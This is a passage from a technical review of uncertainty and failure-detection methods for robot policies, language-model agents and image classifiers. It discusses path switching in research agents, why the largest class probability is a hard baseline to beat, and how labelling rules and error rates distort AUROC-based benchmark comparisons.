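A developer who doubled the number of steps to make movements more accurate could therefore halve BayesDiff's score without noticing, and an alarm set to the old threshold might stop sounding. An AUROC test might not reveal the problem, because AUROC ignores the scale of the scores. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed several others on three robot benchmarks, including for failure detection. But a more accurate variance does not necessarily give an earlier warning, and only a test of lead times can show whether it does.

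A policy's internal activity can show signs of failure other than uncertainty. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a policy's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features represent something recognisable, such as "the gripper is near the bowl". If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, the robot is probably about to close its gripper too early.

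With one policy in simulation, the detector had an AUROC of 0.991. A detector that used the policy's unprocessed activity had an AUROC of 0.988 and raised twice as many false alarms. But these detectors learned from labelled failures, whereas FIPER needs only successful runs, so comparing their results directly would be unfair.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained the detector to recognise failures that had already begun, using only the part of each failed run after the failure's onset. They place the onset at the last time the robot drops the object, or at the time by which a set share of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reaches, whichever comes first. Since a run can count as failing because it has fallen behind the successful runs, the detector may partly measure slowness, and comparing it with a simple timer would show how much.

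### Language model agents on research questions

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty throughout long runs of language model agents. They ran five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on 646 questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, BrowseComp-zh is its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many fields. The agents could search the web and open pages, with at most 80 such actions per run. Each model attempted each question eight times, for nearly 26,000 runs in total.

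The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at each step, and the researchers computed four more scores from the token probabilities. To see how the scores changed over time, they measured AUROC at every tenth of the run, using only runs of at least 11 steps. They did this for each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and averaged the results.

At the end of the run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no score had a mean above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway mean only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five scores did no better than stated confidence alone. The largest model, Kimi K2.6, had a halfway AUROC of 0.67 for stated confidence, while the other four models had values between 0.56 and 0.59.

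The difference matters to someone who wants to stop failing runs. On average, 62 of 100 runs failed. Stopping every run with confidence below 0.8 at the halfway point would have caught about 38 of those failures, but also about 18 of the 38 runs that went on to succeed. The same rule applied at the end would have flagged about 29 failures and only one or two successes.

The confidences were poorly calibrated throughout. Halfway through, the mean confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%, with an ECE of 0.463. By the end, the mean confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE to 0.342. Both ECEs nearly equal the mean confidence minus the success rate, so the models must have been overconfident in almost every bin. The order of the final confidences was useful even though their values were poorly calibrated, as in the conjecture study by Khaitan and colleagues.

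The main prompt weakens the halfway results because it asked how likely the next action was to retrieve relevant information. An agent can be right to expect a useful search result in a run that later fails, so the halfway ECE compares confidence in the next action with how often whole runs succeed. Li and colleagues also tested one model on the two web benchmarks with two prompts that asked for the chance that the current path would lead to the correct answer. They saw the same pattern of weak early values and a sharp rise near the end. The wording of the main prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the two additional prompts still did not ask whether the agent would succeed by some other path.

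The researchers also measured progress as a percentage of each run's final length, which an operator can't know in advance. Comparing runs after the same number of steps might give higher or lower values.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early values to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one of their examples, the agent has to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidences of 70% and 65%. It then tries the Nobel clue, at 60%. At the fourth of seven steps, it combines the clues, and its confidence falls to its lowest point, 55%. That search leads it to the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence climbs to 95%.

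If agents switch paths, a score can be nearly uninformative about the outcome even if it describes the current path perfectly. Suppose that half of all runs are on a good path midway and half are on a bad one. If agents stay on their path, they succeed 80% of the time on a good path and 20% on a bad one, and a score that identifies the path has an AUROC of 0.80. Now suppose that agents abandon their path in 80% of runs, whether it is good or bad, and then succeed half the time. Runs that were on a good path succeed 56% of the time (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5), and the others succeed 44% of the time. The AUROC of the same score falls to 0.56.

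To find switches, the researchers searched the transcripts for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They checked the method against 200 transcripts they had labelled by hand. Almost every switch it found was real, but it missed about a quarter of the real switches. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam.

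Confidence became more informative after the last switch. In the five steps before it, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in all 15 combinations. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

Hard questions might cause both more switching and less informative confidence. The researchers therefore divided one model's BrowseComp questions by how many of the eight attempts succeeded:

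| Questions | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (0–2 successes) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium (3–5) | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy (6–8) | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The rise within each group makes difficulty an unlikely explanation. But the later measurement is also closer to the end of the run, when the agent may already have found an answer and started to check it, so confidence could become more informative even without a switch. Nobody can identify the last switch until the run is over, and an agent often stops switching because it has found something. A better comparison would measure confidence at the same distance from the end in runs without a switch.

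### When early actions limit later ones

If early confidence is uninformative because agents can change course, it should predict outcomes better in tasks where changing course is difficult. An agent searching the web loses only time when it starts on a new path, because its searches don't change the web, whereas a coding agent that has overwritten a file has to work with the result.

Li and colleagues tested this idea on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. These are the AUROCs of stated confidence:

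| Point in the run | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 |
| 50% | 0.717 | 0.781 | 0.655 |
| 70% | 0.716 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| End | 0.789 | 0.866 | 0.851 |

The same models had halfway values of 0.58 to 0.59 on the research questions. Terminal-Bench runs also had fewer switches, averaging 2.1 per run compared with 8.5 on BrowseComp.

Humanity's Last Exam fits the explanation less well. Its runs averaged only 1.3 switches, fewer than on Terminal-Bench, so midway confidence should have been at least as informative there. Yet GLM-4.7's reported intermediate AUROCs on the research tasks are only 0.56 to 0.62. The switch counts include short runs, which the AUROC analysis left out, so the longer runs may have had more switches than the average. Separate results for runs with few and many switches on the same benchmark would be more convincing.

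The difficulty of the tasks might also explain the Terminal-Bench results. The AUROC values at 20% of the run are nearly as high as those at 70%. If the models' confidence responded to mistakes during the run, its AUROC should rise as the mistakes accumulate. A nearly constant AUROC is easier to explain if the models' confidence reflects the difficulty of the task from the beginning. Comparing repeated attempts at the same task, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend, would separate these two explanations.

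Evidence from physical systems is mixed. A car drifting towards the edge of the road has little time to change course, and the driving ensemble often gave a warning three seconds ahead. FIPER had a lower balanced accuracy on a sorting task, where a block that falls off the table and misses its box ends the run, than on pushing a T-shaped object, where the robot can correct a bad push. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this counts only slightly against the explanation. The early warnings that Tayebati and colleagues report for customer-service agents would fit it, but they can't count as support without a false-alarm rate.

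Failures on research questions also seem more predictable than stated confidence suggests. Li and colleagues had a second language model, GLM-5.1, monitor GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp transcripts for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the run, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At 70%, the values were 0.73 and 0.58. The agent's confidence was better only at the end, at 0.93 compared with 0.81. Measuring progress as a percentage of the run may have helped the monitor, because halfway comes later in a long run, when more failed searches have accumulated. Still, the result suggests that the agent's ability to change course only partly explains why its early confidence is uninformative.

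An experiment could vary how easily an agent can change course while keeping the task the same. For example, half of the coding runs could include a command that restores the files to any earlier state. If the explanation is right, early confidence should predict less in those runs, provided that attempts are compared on the same task after the same number of steps. An experiment could also make changing course harder by giving research agents too few searches to abandon one path and try another.

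Shen and colleagues located failures by restarting agents many times from the middle of their runs. The same method could show how predictable the outcome is at that point. If the chance of success is about the same in runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed, no score could have predicted the outcome well. If the chances differ and the agent's confidence does not follow them, a better score could give an earlier warning.

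### Restarting at the end or interrupting midway

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on stated confidence. AUQ interrupts the agent whenever its confidence falls below 0.8 and makes it reflect and plan again. BrowseConf-Neg lets the agent finish. If the final confidence is below 0.9, it tells the agent that its answer was probably wrong and makes it start again, for up to ten attempts in total.

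Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps with two models and on all three research benchmarks, and accuracy kept rising with each extra attempt. The researchers recommend restarting for agents that do research.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two methods also respond differently to low confidence. AUQ continues the same run, while BrowseConf-Neg starts a new one and rules out an answer. Even if the warning is correct, interrupting might do worse because reflection helps little. A direct test would compare restarting after low confidence midway with restarting after low confidence at the end, using the same restart method and total number of steps. Restarting midway would save the remaining steps of each abandoned run but, at the halfway error rates above, would also abandon nearly half of the runs that would have succeeded.

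Restarting also requires a task that can begin again from the same state. A research agent can discard a wrong answer before anyone sees it, but starting over doesn't undo actions that have lasting effects.

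## Why one kind of failure is not enough

A car that drifts off the road and a research agent that keeps changing its line of search fail in different ways, and an uncertainty score that detects one failure may not detect the other. Single predictions also go wrong for different reasons. A test with only one kind of error can't show how well a score detects the rest.

### Five sources of error

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. Users may give it a photograph of a meerkat, a house number, or an ape of a breed missing from its training data. The classifier can still get the ape right, but any answer it gives about the meerkat or the house number will be wrong.

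A test can include at least five sources of error:

| Source of error | Example | Scores that should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Hard but familiar case | A cat that looks like a dog | Low class probability, because two classes fit the image almost equally well |
| Noisy or altered input | A foggy or heavily compressed photograph | Low class probability, if the change hides what separates the classes |
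| Class the predictor never learned | A meerkat | Distance from the training data |
| Misleading input | An image that an attacker has altered to cause an error | Instability when the tester makes further small changes |
| Wrong answer given consistently | A widespread misconception | A check against outside evidence, or a score trained on known errors |

Hard but familiar cases are common in ordinary tests. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of an image classifier with ten classes, the most frequent mistakes were labelling dogs as cats (67 images) and cats as dogs (66 images).

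Class probabilities are less reliable when an input belongs to a class the predictor never learned, because they must add up to 1 over the classes it knows. If a meerkat looks much more like an ape than a bear, the predictor may give "ape" a probability of 0.95. The last row of the table can overlap with the others, since a predictor can also be consistently wrong about a blurred image or an unfamiliar animal.

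### How the simplest score fared

By 2022, four separate fields were studying how to catch a classifier's errors, each with its own tests. Researchers used AUROC on ordinary test data for misclassification detection, risk–coverage curves for selective classification, and proper scoring rules for predictive uncertainty. For out-of-distribution detection, they tested whether a score could distinguish new classes from familiar ones.

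Jaeger and colleagues set three requirements for a common test. It should use a single measure that works for any score and reflects changes in the classifier's accuracy. It should also cover many sources of error and count the classifier's errors rather than unusual inputs. If the classifier correctly identifies an ape of an unfamiliar breed, a test of unusual inputs may reward a score for flagging the image, even though flagging it would lose the user a correct answer.

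The researchers chose AURC as the measure, though some of them later proposed AUGRC instead. Their datasets included tissue slides, wildlife camera photographs, and pictures of everyday objects. Some tests used new varieties of a known class, and others used 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. To test new classes, they either held back some classes during training or took images from a different dataset, such as one of house numbers.

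No method beat the largest class probability across this range of errors. Jaeger and colleagues found that methods from out-of-distribution detection did better only when the new classes were very different from the training data. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) also found no score that consistently beat the largest class probability at detecting errors.

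The baseline has remained hard to beat. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared it with 18 other existing scores on ImageNet classifiers, using corrupted images, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs. In the main results, 17 of the 18 had a worse average excess AURC than the baseline for all three networks tested, and the other was better for two of the three.

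Their own method, CANARY, starts from the network's internal representation of an image, a list of several hundred numbers or more. It removes the main patterns of variation, which mostly separate the classes and are therefore already reflected in the confidence. It then measures how far the remainder lies from that of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, and combines this distance with the largest class probability. These are the average AUROCs, alongside those of the Mahalanobis distance, a common measure of how far an image lies from the training classes:

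| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

CANARY matched or improved the baseline's excess AURC in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test condition, but the gains in the table are less than 0.01. CANARY also can't detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class.

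Simply combining confidence with distance from the training data can make error detection worse. In *ShiftGuard*, a combination of confidence, entropy and distance detected errors less well than confidence alone. Shin and Kim's explanation is that confidence already contains most of the information in such distances.

### Unfamiliar inputs and doubtful answers need different boundaries

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier study of calibration training to methods for detecting new classes. It shows that the best rule for rejecting inputs from new classes differs from the best rule for rejecting errors on familiar ones.

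For familiar classes, the best rule is Chow's, which rejects an input when its highest class probability is too low. For new classes, the best rule compares two densities, which describe how common such an input is among familiar cases and among new ones. It rejects the input when

density among familiar cases / density among new cases < share of new cases / share of familiar cases

Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement to separate two equally common classes. The measurement follows a bell curve in each class, centred on −1.5 in one and 1.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Half of all inputs come from new classes, and their measurements are spread evenly between −10 and 10. The second rule then rejects an input when the ratio of densities is below 1.

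| Measurement | Highest class probability | Ratio of densities | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.79 |
| 6 | above 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

At 0, the input is fairly typical of familiar cases, but the classifier can't distinguish between the two classes. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 rejects it, and the density rule accepts it. At 6, Chow's rule accepts the input and the density rule rejects it. The input lies far beyond both classes, but it is so much closer to one of them that the probability of that class is almost 1.

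The last column shows the probability that the input is familiar multiplied by the highest class probability. A user who wants to avoid every kind of wrong answer needs this product. The product depends on how common new classes are, which developers rarely know in advance.

Scores designed for new classes did worse at detecting ordinary errors in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the AUROCs for a 110-layer network:

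| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Largest logit | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| Energy, which combines all the logits | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| ODIN, which alters the image and raises the temperature | 0.795 | 0.690 |

None of these scores changes the network's answers, so the comparison is fair. The largest logit does badly because it ignores the second-largest logit. If "cat" and "dog" both have a logit of 10 and the other eight classes have 0, the largest logit is 10 and the top probability is 0.50. If the logit for "dog" is 0 instead, the largest logit is still 10, but the top probability is above 0.99.

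The conflict does not always arise. Training on extra images from outside the known classes barely changed the AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 0.900, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 to 0.838. The flat-minima training described earlier improved detection of ordinary errors, and Zhu and colleagues report that models trained this way also detected new classes well.

### Can one method separate the causes of uncertainty?

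A system that measured noise and missing knowledge separately might let a user tell a hard but familiar case from an unfamiliar one. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested whether existing methods can separate the two, comparing 19 methods on 13 tasks, mainly with one network design on ImageNet.

The standard formula did not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because its estimates of the two rose and fell together. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data. But the researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, well below the 0.78 or more that they measured on ImageNet.

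They also tested each kind of uncertainty directly. For epistemic uncertainty, they measured how well the scores separated slightly corrupted images from clean ones. For aleatoric uncertainty, they compared the scores with how much human annotators disagreed about each image. The Mahalanobis distance was best at detecting corrupted images, but it was unrelated to annotator disagreement and could not detect errors on ordinary images. Its lead also came from tuning on the same strength of corruption as in the test, and disappeared when the researchers made the corruption stronger.

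The Mahalanobis distance's failure on the other tasks could be useful. Its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15, so the two scores measure largely different things. Using a separate score for each cause of uncertainty therefore looks more promising than splitting one score in two.

No method was best on every task. Two methods that predict a distribution over class probabilities were clearly the best at ranking errors as more uncertain than correct answers. But they were less accurate, and they lost this advantage when methods were compared by the accuracy of the answers left after rejecting the most uncertain ones. Temperature scaling was among the best methods for calibration but no better than the ordinary network at ranking errors.

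### Altered and misleading inputs

Another way to look for errors is to change the input slightly and see whether the answer changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) made six small changes to each image, such as rotating it by two degrees or adding faint noise. Their score combines how often the label stayed the same with how little the confidence changed.

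On unaltered test images, this score was worse at detecting errors than the largest class probability. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, their average AUROCs were 0.819 and 0.876, respectively. The score also took at least eight times as long to compute.

Kalita and Singh explain the result with an inequality. A change to the image can alter the label only if

gap between the two largest logits ≤ √2 × size of the change in the logits

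The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the individual logits. A change of size 2 can shrink the gap between the top two logits by at most √2 × 2, or about 2.8, so it can't change the label if the gap is 5. The confidence already reflects the gap, so stability adds information only if the logits change more for wrong answers than for right ones with the same gap. In the tests, the size of the change was barely better than chance at detecting errors among images with similar gaps (AUROC 0.515).

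Stability helped when the confidence itself was distorted. The researchers altered images to cause errors, changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. The stability score separated altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence, measured as the largest class probability. The altered images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones, so a user who trusted confidence would have favoured the wrong images.

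These figures are for detecting attacks rather than errors, and an attack doesn't always change the answer. An attacker who knows about the stability check can also choose changes that keep the wrong label stable, although such attacks succeeded much less often. The stability score again beat the gap between the logits on noisy images, but not on images altered in other ways.

### Mistakes that every sample repeats

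Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its networks make. If all five networks in an ensemble label a dog as a cat with a probability of 0.99, the average probability is 0.99 and the disagreement is zero. Networks trained on the same data can easily share such mistakes.

The same happens when a tester samples several answers from one language model. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. Ten independent samples will all give that answer about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A thousand samples would only give a more precise estimate of the 95% agreement.

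*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) counted such errors on 100 trivia questions by comparing each answer with three further samples from the same model. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight, or 6 of 17 (35%) in total. With so few errors, the true share could be from about 14% to 62%, even if we treat the two models' errors as independent.

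These errors may have been detectable with another score. Agreement among samples had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 for the two models, while the models' stated confidence had 0.956 and 0.937. If the AUROC of 0.956 covers the same nine errors, the four unanimous ones must have had lower stated confidence than at least 90% of the correct answers, on average. For the other model's two unanimous errors, the corresponding minimum is about 75%.

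Whether an error counts as "confident" therefore depends on the score used. Phillips and colleagues' probe similarly gave high risk scores to some wrong answers whose entropy was almost zero. To look for such errors, testers can select the answers on which all samples agree and measure how well a second score separates right from wrong among them.

Kalita and Singh did this for images. In each run, the network classified about 600 images with a confidence of at least 0.90 and got 15 of them wrong. Within this group, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508 for detecting the errors, almost exactly chance. The gap between the two largest logits had an AUROC of 0.773, so the network's outputs contained some information about its errors even when it was confident.

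### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

One possible remedy is to train a language model on its own record of right and wrong answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics did not appear in the training set.

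Accuracy here means the probability the model gives to the correct option. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was only 0.04 before training and 0.73 after.

The researchers then asked what the trained models had learned to predict. For each question, they also calculated the model's consistency, which measures how far its answers concentrate on one option:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the answer probabilities / highest possible entropy

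Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't. A confidence score that follows consistency would be the same in both cases.

On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. This confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, it correlated less with consistency (0.84) than with accuracy (0.99).

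Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test questions were close to the training questions, while the medical test covered new specialties. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training set.

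The models' confidence estimates may be as good as their limited information allows. Suppose 80% of a model's consistent answers are right, but the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. Giving every consistent answer a confidence of 0.8 then minimises the average squared error, although it doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

These results come from factual questions that the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models or models that reason first may behave differently. The results still give testers a reason to include topics far from the data used to train a confidence score, because testing the score only on questions similar to its training data could make it look much better at detecting consistent mistakes than it is on other topics.

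### Erratic robots and confident robots

Robots can also fail while behaving consistently. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with separate detectors for two kinds of failure, erratic behaviour and lack of progress.

Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and then plan again. Successive plans overlap in time, so the first detector compares the movements they set out for the same moments. Large differences suggest that the robot is behaving erratically.

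A robot that keeps pushing smoothly against the wrong side of a box would not set off this detector, because its plans agree. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, to judge whether the task is progressing. That model could detect that the box is still open, but it may not flag jerky movements while the task is on schedule. FIPER also combines two scores, but both respond to unfamiliar images or uncertain movements, so both could miss a robot that is confidently stuck in a familiar scene.

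Adding a detector can also add false alarms. If two detectors each flag 5% of successful runs and either can raise the alarm, the combined false-alarm rate can be as high as 10%, so the tester has to set the thresholds for the combined alarm.

### Reporting each kind of failure

Agia reports erratic failures and failures of progress separately for a box-closing task. Other tests should do the same, because a pooled result depends on the mix of errors. If the tester compares every type of error with the same set of correct answers, then

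pooled AUROC = sum over error types of (share of errors × AUROC for that type)

Suppose a test contains 90 hard but familiar errors and 10 consistent mistakes, while the two types are equally common in use:

| Score | AUROC on familiar errors | AUROC on consistent mistakes | Pooled AUROC in the test | Pooled AUROC in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.895 | 0.675 |
| Second score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

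The first score does better on the test, but the second works better in practice. If results are reported separately for each kind of error, users can calculate the pooled figure for their own mix of errors.

Pooling can also reward a score for merely recognising foggy images, just as it can reward a monitor for recognising hard tasks.

Testers should therefore report the AUROC within each group, the number of errors it is based on, and a pooled result with the groups mixed in the proportions they expect in use. The classifier cannot correctly label inputs from new classes, so testers have to compare its errors on them with its correct answers on familiar inputs, and should state which familiar inputs they used.

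## How the choice of benchmark changes the verdict

Two research groups can test the same uncertainty scores on the same model and rank them differently. One possible reason is a different mix of errors. The groups may also label answers by different rules, use questions of different difficulty, collect too few errors, or adjust settings after seeing the results.

### Who decides which answers are wrong?

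*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of 159 papers on uncertainty in language models, found that 146 tested uncertainty scores against the correctness of answers. Of these, 81 reported only ranking measures such as AUROC. Their conclusions depend on the labels that mark each answer as right or wrong.

Free-text answers are difficult to label as right or wrong because a right answer can take many forms. Many testers compare a model's answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, a measure developed for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Under one common rule, the answer counts as right if F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) is above 0.3. Alternatively,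 a second language model can judge whether the answer agrees with the reference.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested six uncertainty scores with both kinds of label. These are the AUROCs for Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google:

| Score | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with a judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (internal representations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
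| EigenScore (internal representations) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet (internal representations) | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity falls almost to chance. But ROUGE-L labels don't always give a higher AUROC. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.733 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.789 with the judge's.

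To find out which labels to trust, the researchers had three people assess 200 of Mistral's answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two automatic methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample.

A researcher could exploit this disagreement by choosing the labels that favour a particular method. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, measured how much this would help. They compared 14 scores on question-answering tests and counted how often each was among the best three, first with an average over several judges and then with the most favourable labels for that score:

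| Score | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised semantic entropy | 56% | 67% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 38% | 69% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |

With a free choice of labels, even answer length could look like one of the best methods in more than half of the tests.

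Verdicts also differ between judges, and the same judge can give a different verdict when it is rerun or given a different prompt. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance reached 0.04, which is as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore recommend computing the AUROC separately for each of several judges and prompts, then averaging the results.

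They also recommend tasks with an exact check, such as programming problems with automatic tests. On one such task, writing text under constraints like a fixed word count, most judges ranked the uncertainty scores differently from the exact check. The judges tended to reject texts that didn't resemble the reference, even though very different texts can satisfy the same constraints. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, gave a ranking that correlated with the exact one.

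### When the score and the labels share a bias

Random labelling mistakes pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for this effect, which simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here a is the share of answers labelled right that are actually right, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that are actually wrong. The formula assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Every method's result then shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking changes only by chance.

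Labelling mistakes can greatly lower the measured AUROC when few answers are wrong. Suppose a score has a true AUROC of 0.90 and the labelling rule mislabels 10% of answers at random. If half the answers are wrong, the measured AUROC is 0.82. If only 5% are wrong, most of the answers labelled as wrong are correct, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.63.

Labelling mistakes do more harm when they depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score, because they can then change how the methods rank. Answer length is the best-documented example. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probability and so higher uncertainty. ROUGE-L's precision also falls as the answer gets longer.

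Suppose a model answers eight questions whose reference answers are single words. Half of its answers are right, and whether an answer is right is unrelated to its length. Each word is one token, and each token has a probability of 0.9.

| Answers | Truth | Words | Probability of the answer | F1 | ROUGE-L label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | right |
| 2 | right | 7 | 0.48 | 0.25 | wrong |
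| 2 | wrong | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | 7 | 0.48 | 0 | wrong |

"Paris" gets a ROUGE-L F1 of 1, while "The capital city of France is Paris" gets 0.25 and counts as wrong. The probability of the answer has an AUROC of 0.5 when measured against the truth, which is no better than chance, but 0.83 against the ROUGE-L labels, because both of the answers labelled right are short and most of those labelled wrong are long. A perfect detector that gave every correct answer an uncertainty of 0 and every incorrect one an uncertainty of 1 would also get 0.83 against the ROUGE-L labels, so it would score the same on this benchmark as a measure that can't detect errors at all.

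Santilli and colleagues found the same effect in real tests of eight uncertainty methods, with four models, four datasets and seven ways of labelling answers. Answer length was competitive with the proper methods when the labels were based on word overlap or text similarity. It came last when judges labelled the answers, and the judges' labels also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. Using only ROUGE-L's recall removes the dependence on answer length, but then a model can get credit by listing several answers, one of which is right.

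Answer length can also carry real information about errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues found it among the best three of 14 scores in 31% of tests, compared with the 21% expected by chance, even when they graded answers by averaging several judges. They suggest that a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer. The two studies used different datasets and models, so both results may be correct. So a tester can't assume that better labelling makes length useless, and should measure how well length alone predicts errors.

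Judges can also share a bias with the uncertainty score. If the same language model judges the answers and helps compute the score, the same mistake may affect both. A model that writes in a confident style might also state high confidence and lead a judge to mark a wrong answer as right. Santilli and colleagues suggest style as a possible source of bias but did not measure its effect. They advise checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

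### Easy and hard test sets

Some measures change with the error rate even when the labels are perfect. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues used one network to predict three properties of brain tumours from scans: two genetic changes (an IDH mutation and a 1p/19q co-deletion) and the tumour's grade. These are the results of the same uncertainty score, the entropy of predictions averaged over Monte Carlo dropout, on the three tasks:

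| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Precision–recall area | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| IDH mutation | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Tumour grade | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.12 |

The score works best on tumour grade when judged by the precision–recall area, but on co-deletion when judged by AURC. The network makes the most errors on grade and the fewest on co-deletion. The researchers also report the precision–recall area divided by the error rate, which is 3.6 for co-deletion and 2.0 for grade. But this ratio favours tasks with few errors, because it can't exceed 1 divided by the error rate. Its maximum is about 10 for co-deletion and 3.4 for grade.

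The AUROC also differs between these tasks, so the error rate doesn't explain everything. The formula for AUGRC by Traub and colleagues can isolate the effect of the error rate. Holding the AUROC at 0.84, AUGRC is 0.019 at an error rate of 0.10 and 0.075 at 0.29, so it is almost four times as high on the harder test although the ranking is equally good.

A low error rate may also hide a poor predictor. The network was right 90% of the time, but a program that always answered "no" would have been right 89% of the time, because 205 of the 230 tumours in the co-deletion test had no co-deletion. Judging by the network's accuracy on each class, about 22 of its 24 errors were missed co-deletions. The AUROC of 0.84 therefore mainly measures how well uncertainty picks out tumours with a co-deletion, and is little evidence of how well it flags cases where the network wrongly reported one.

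### Recalibration on a different dataset

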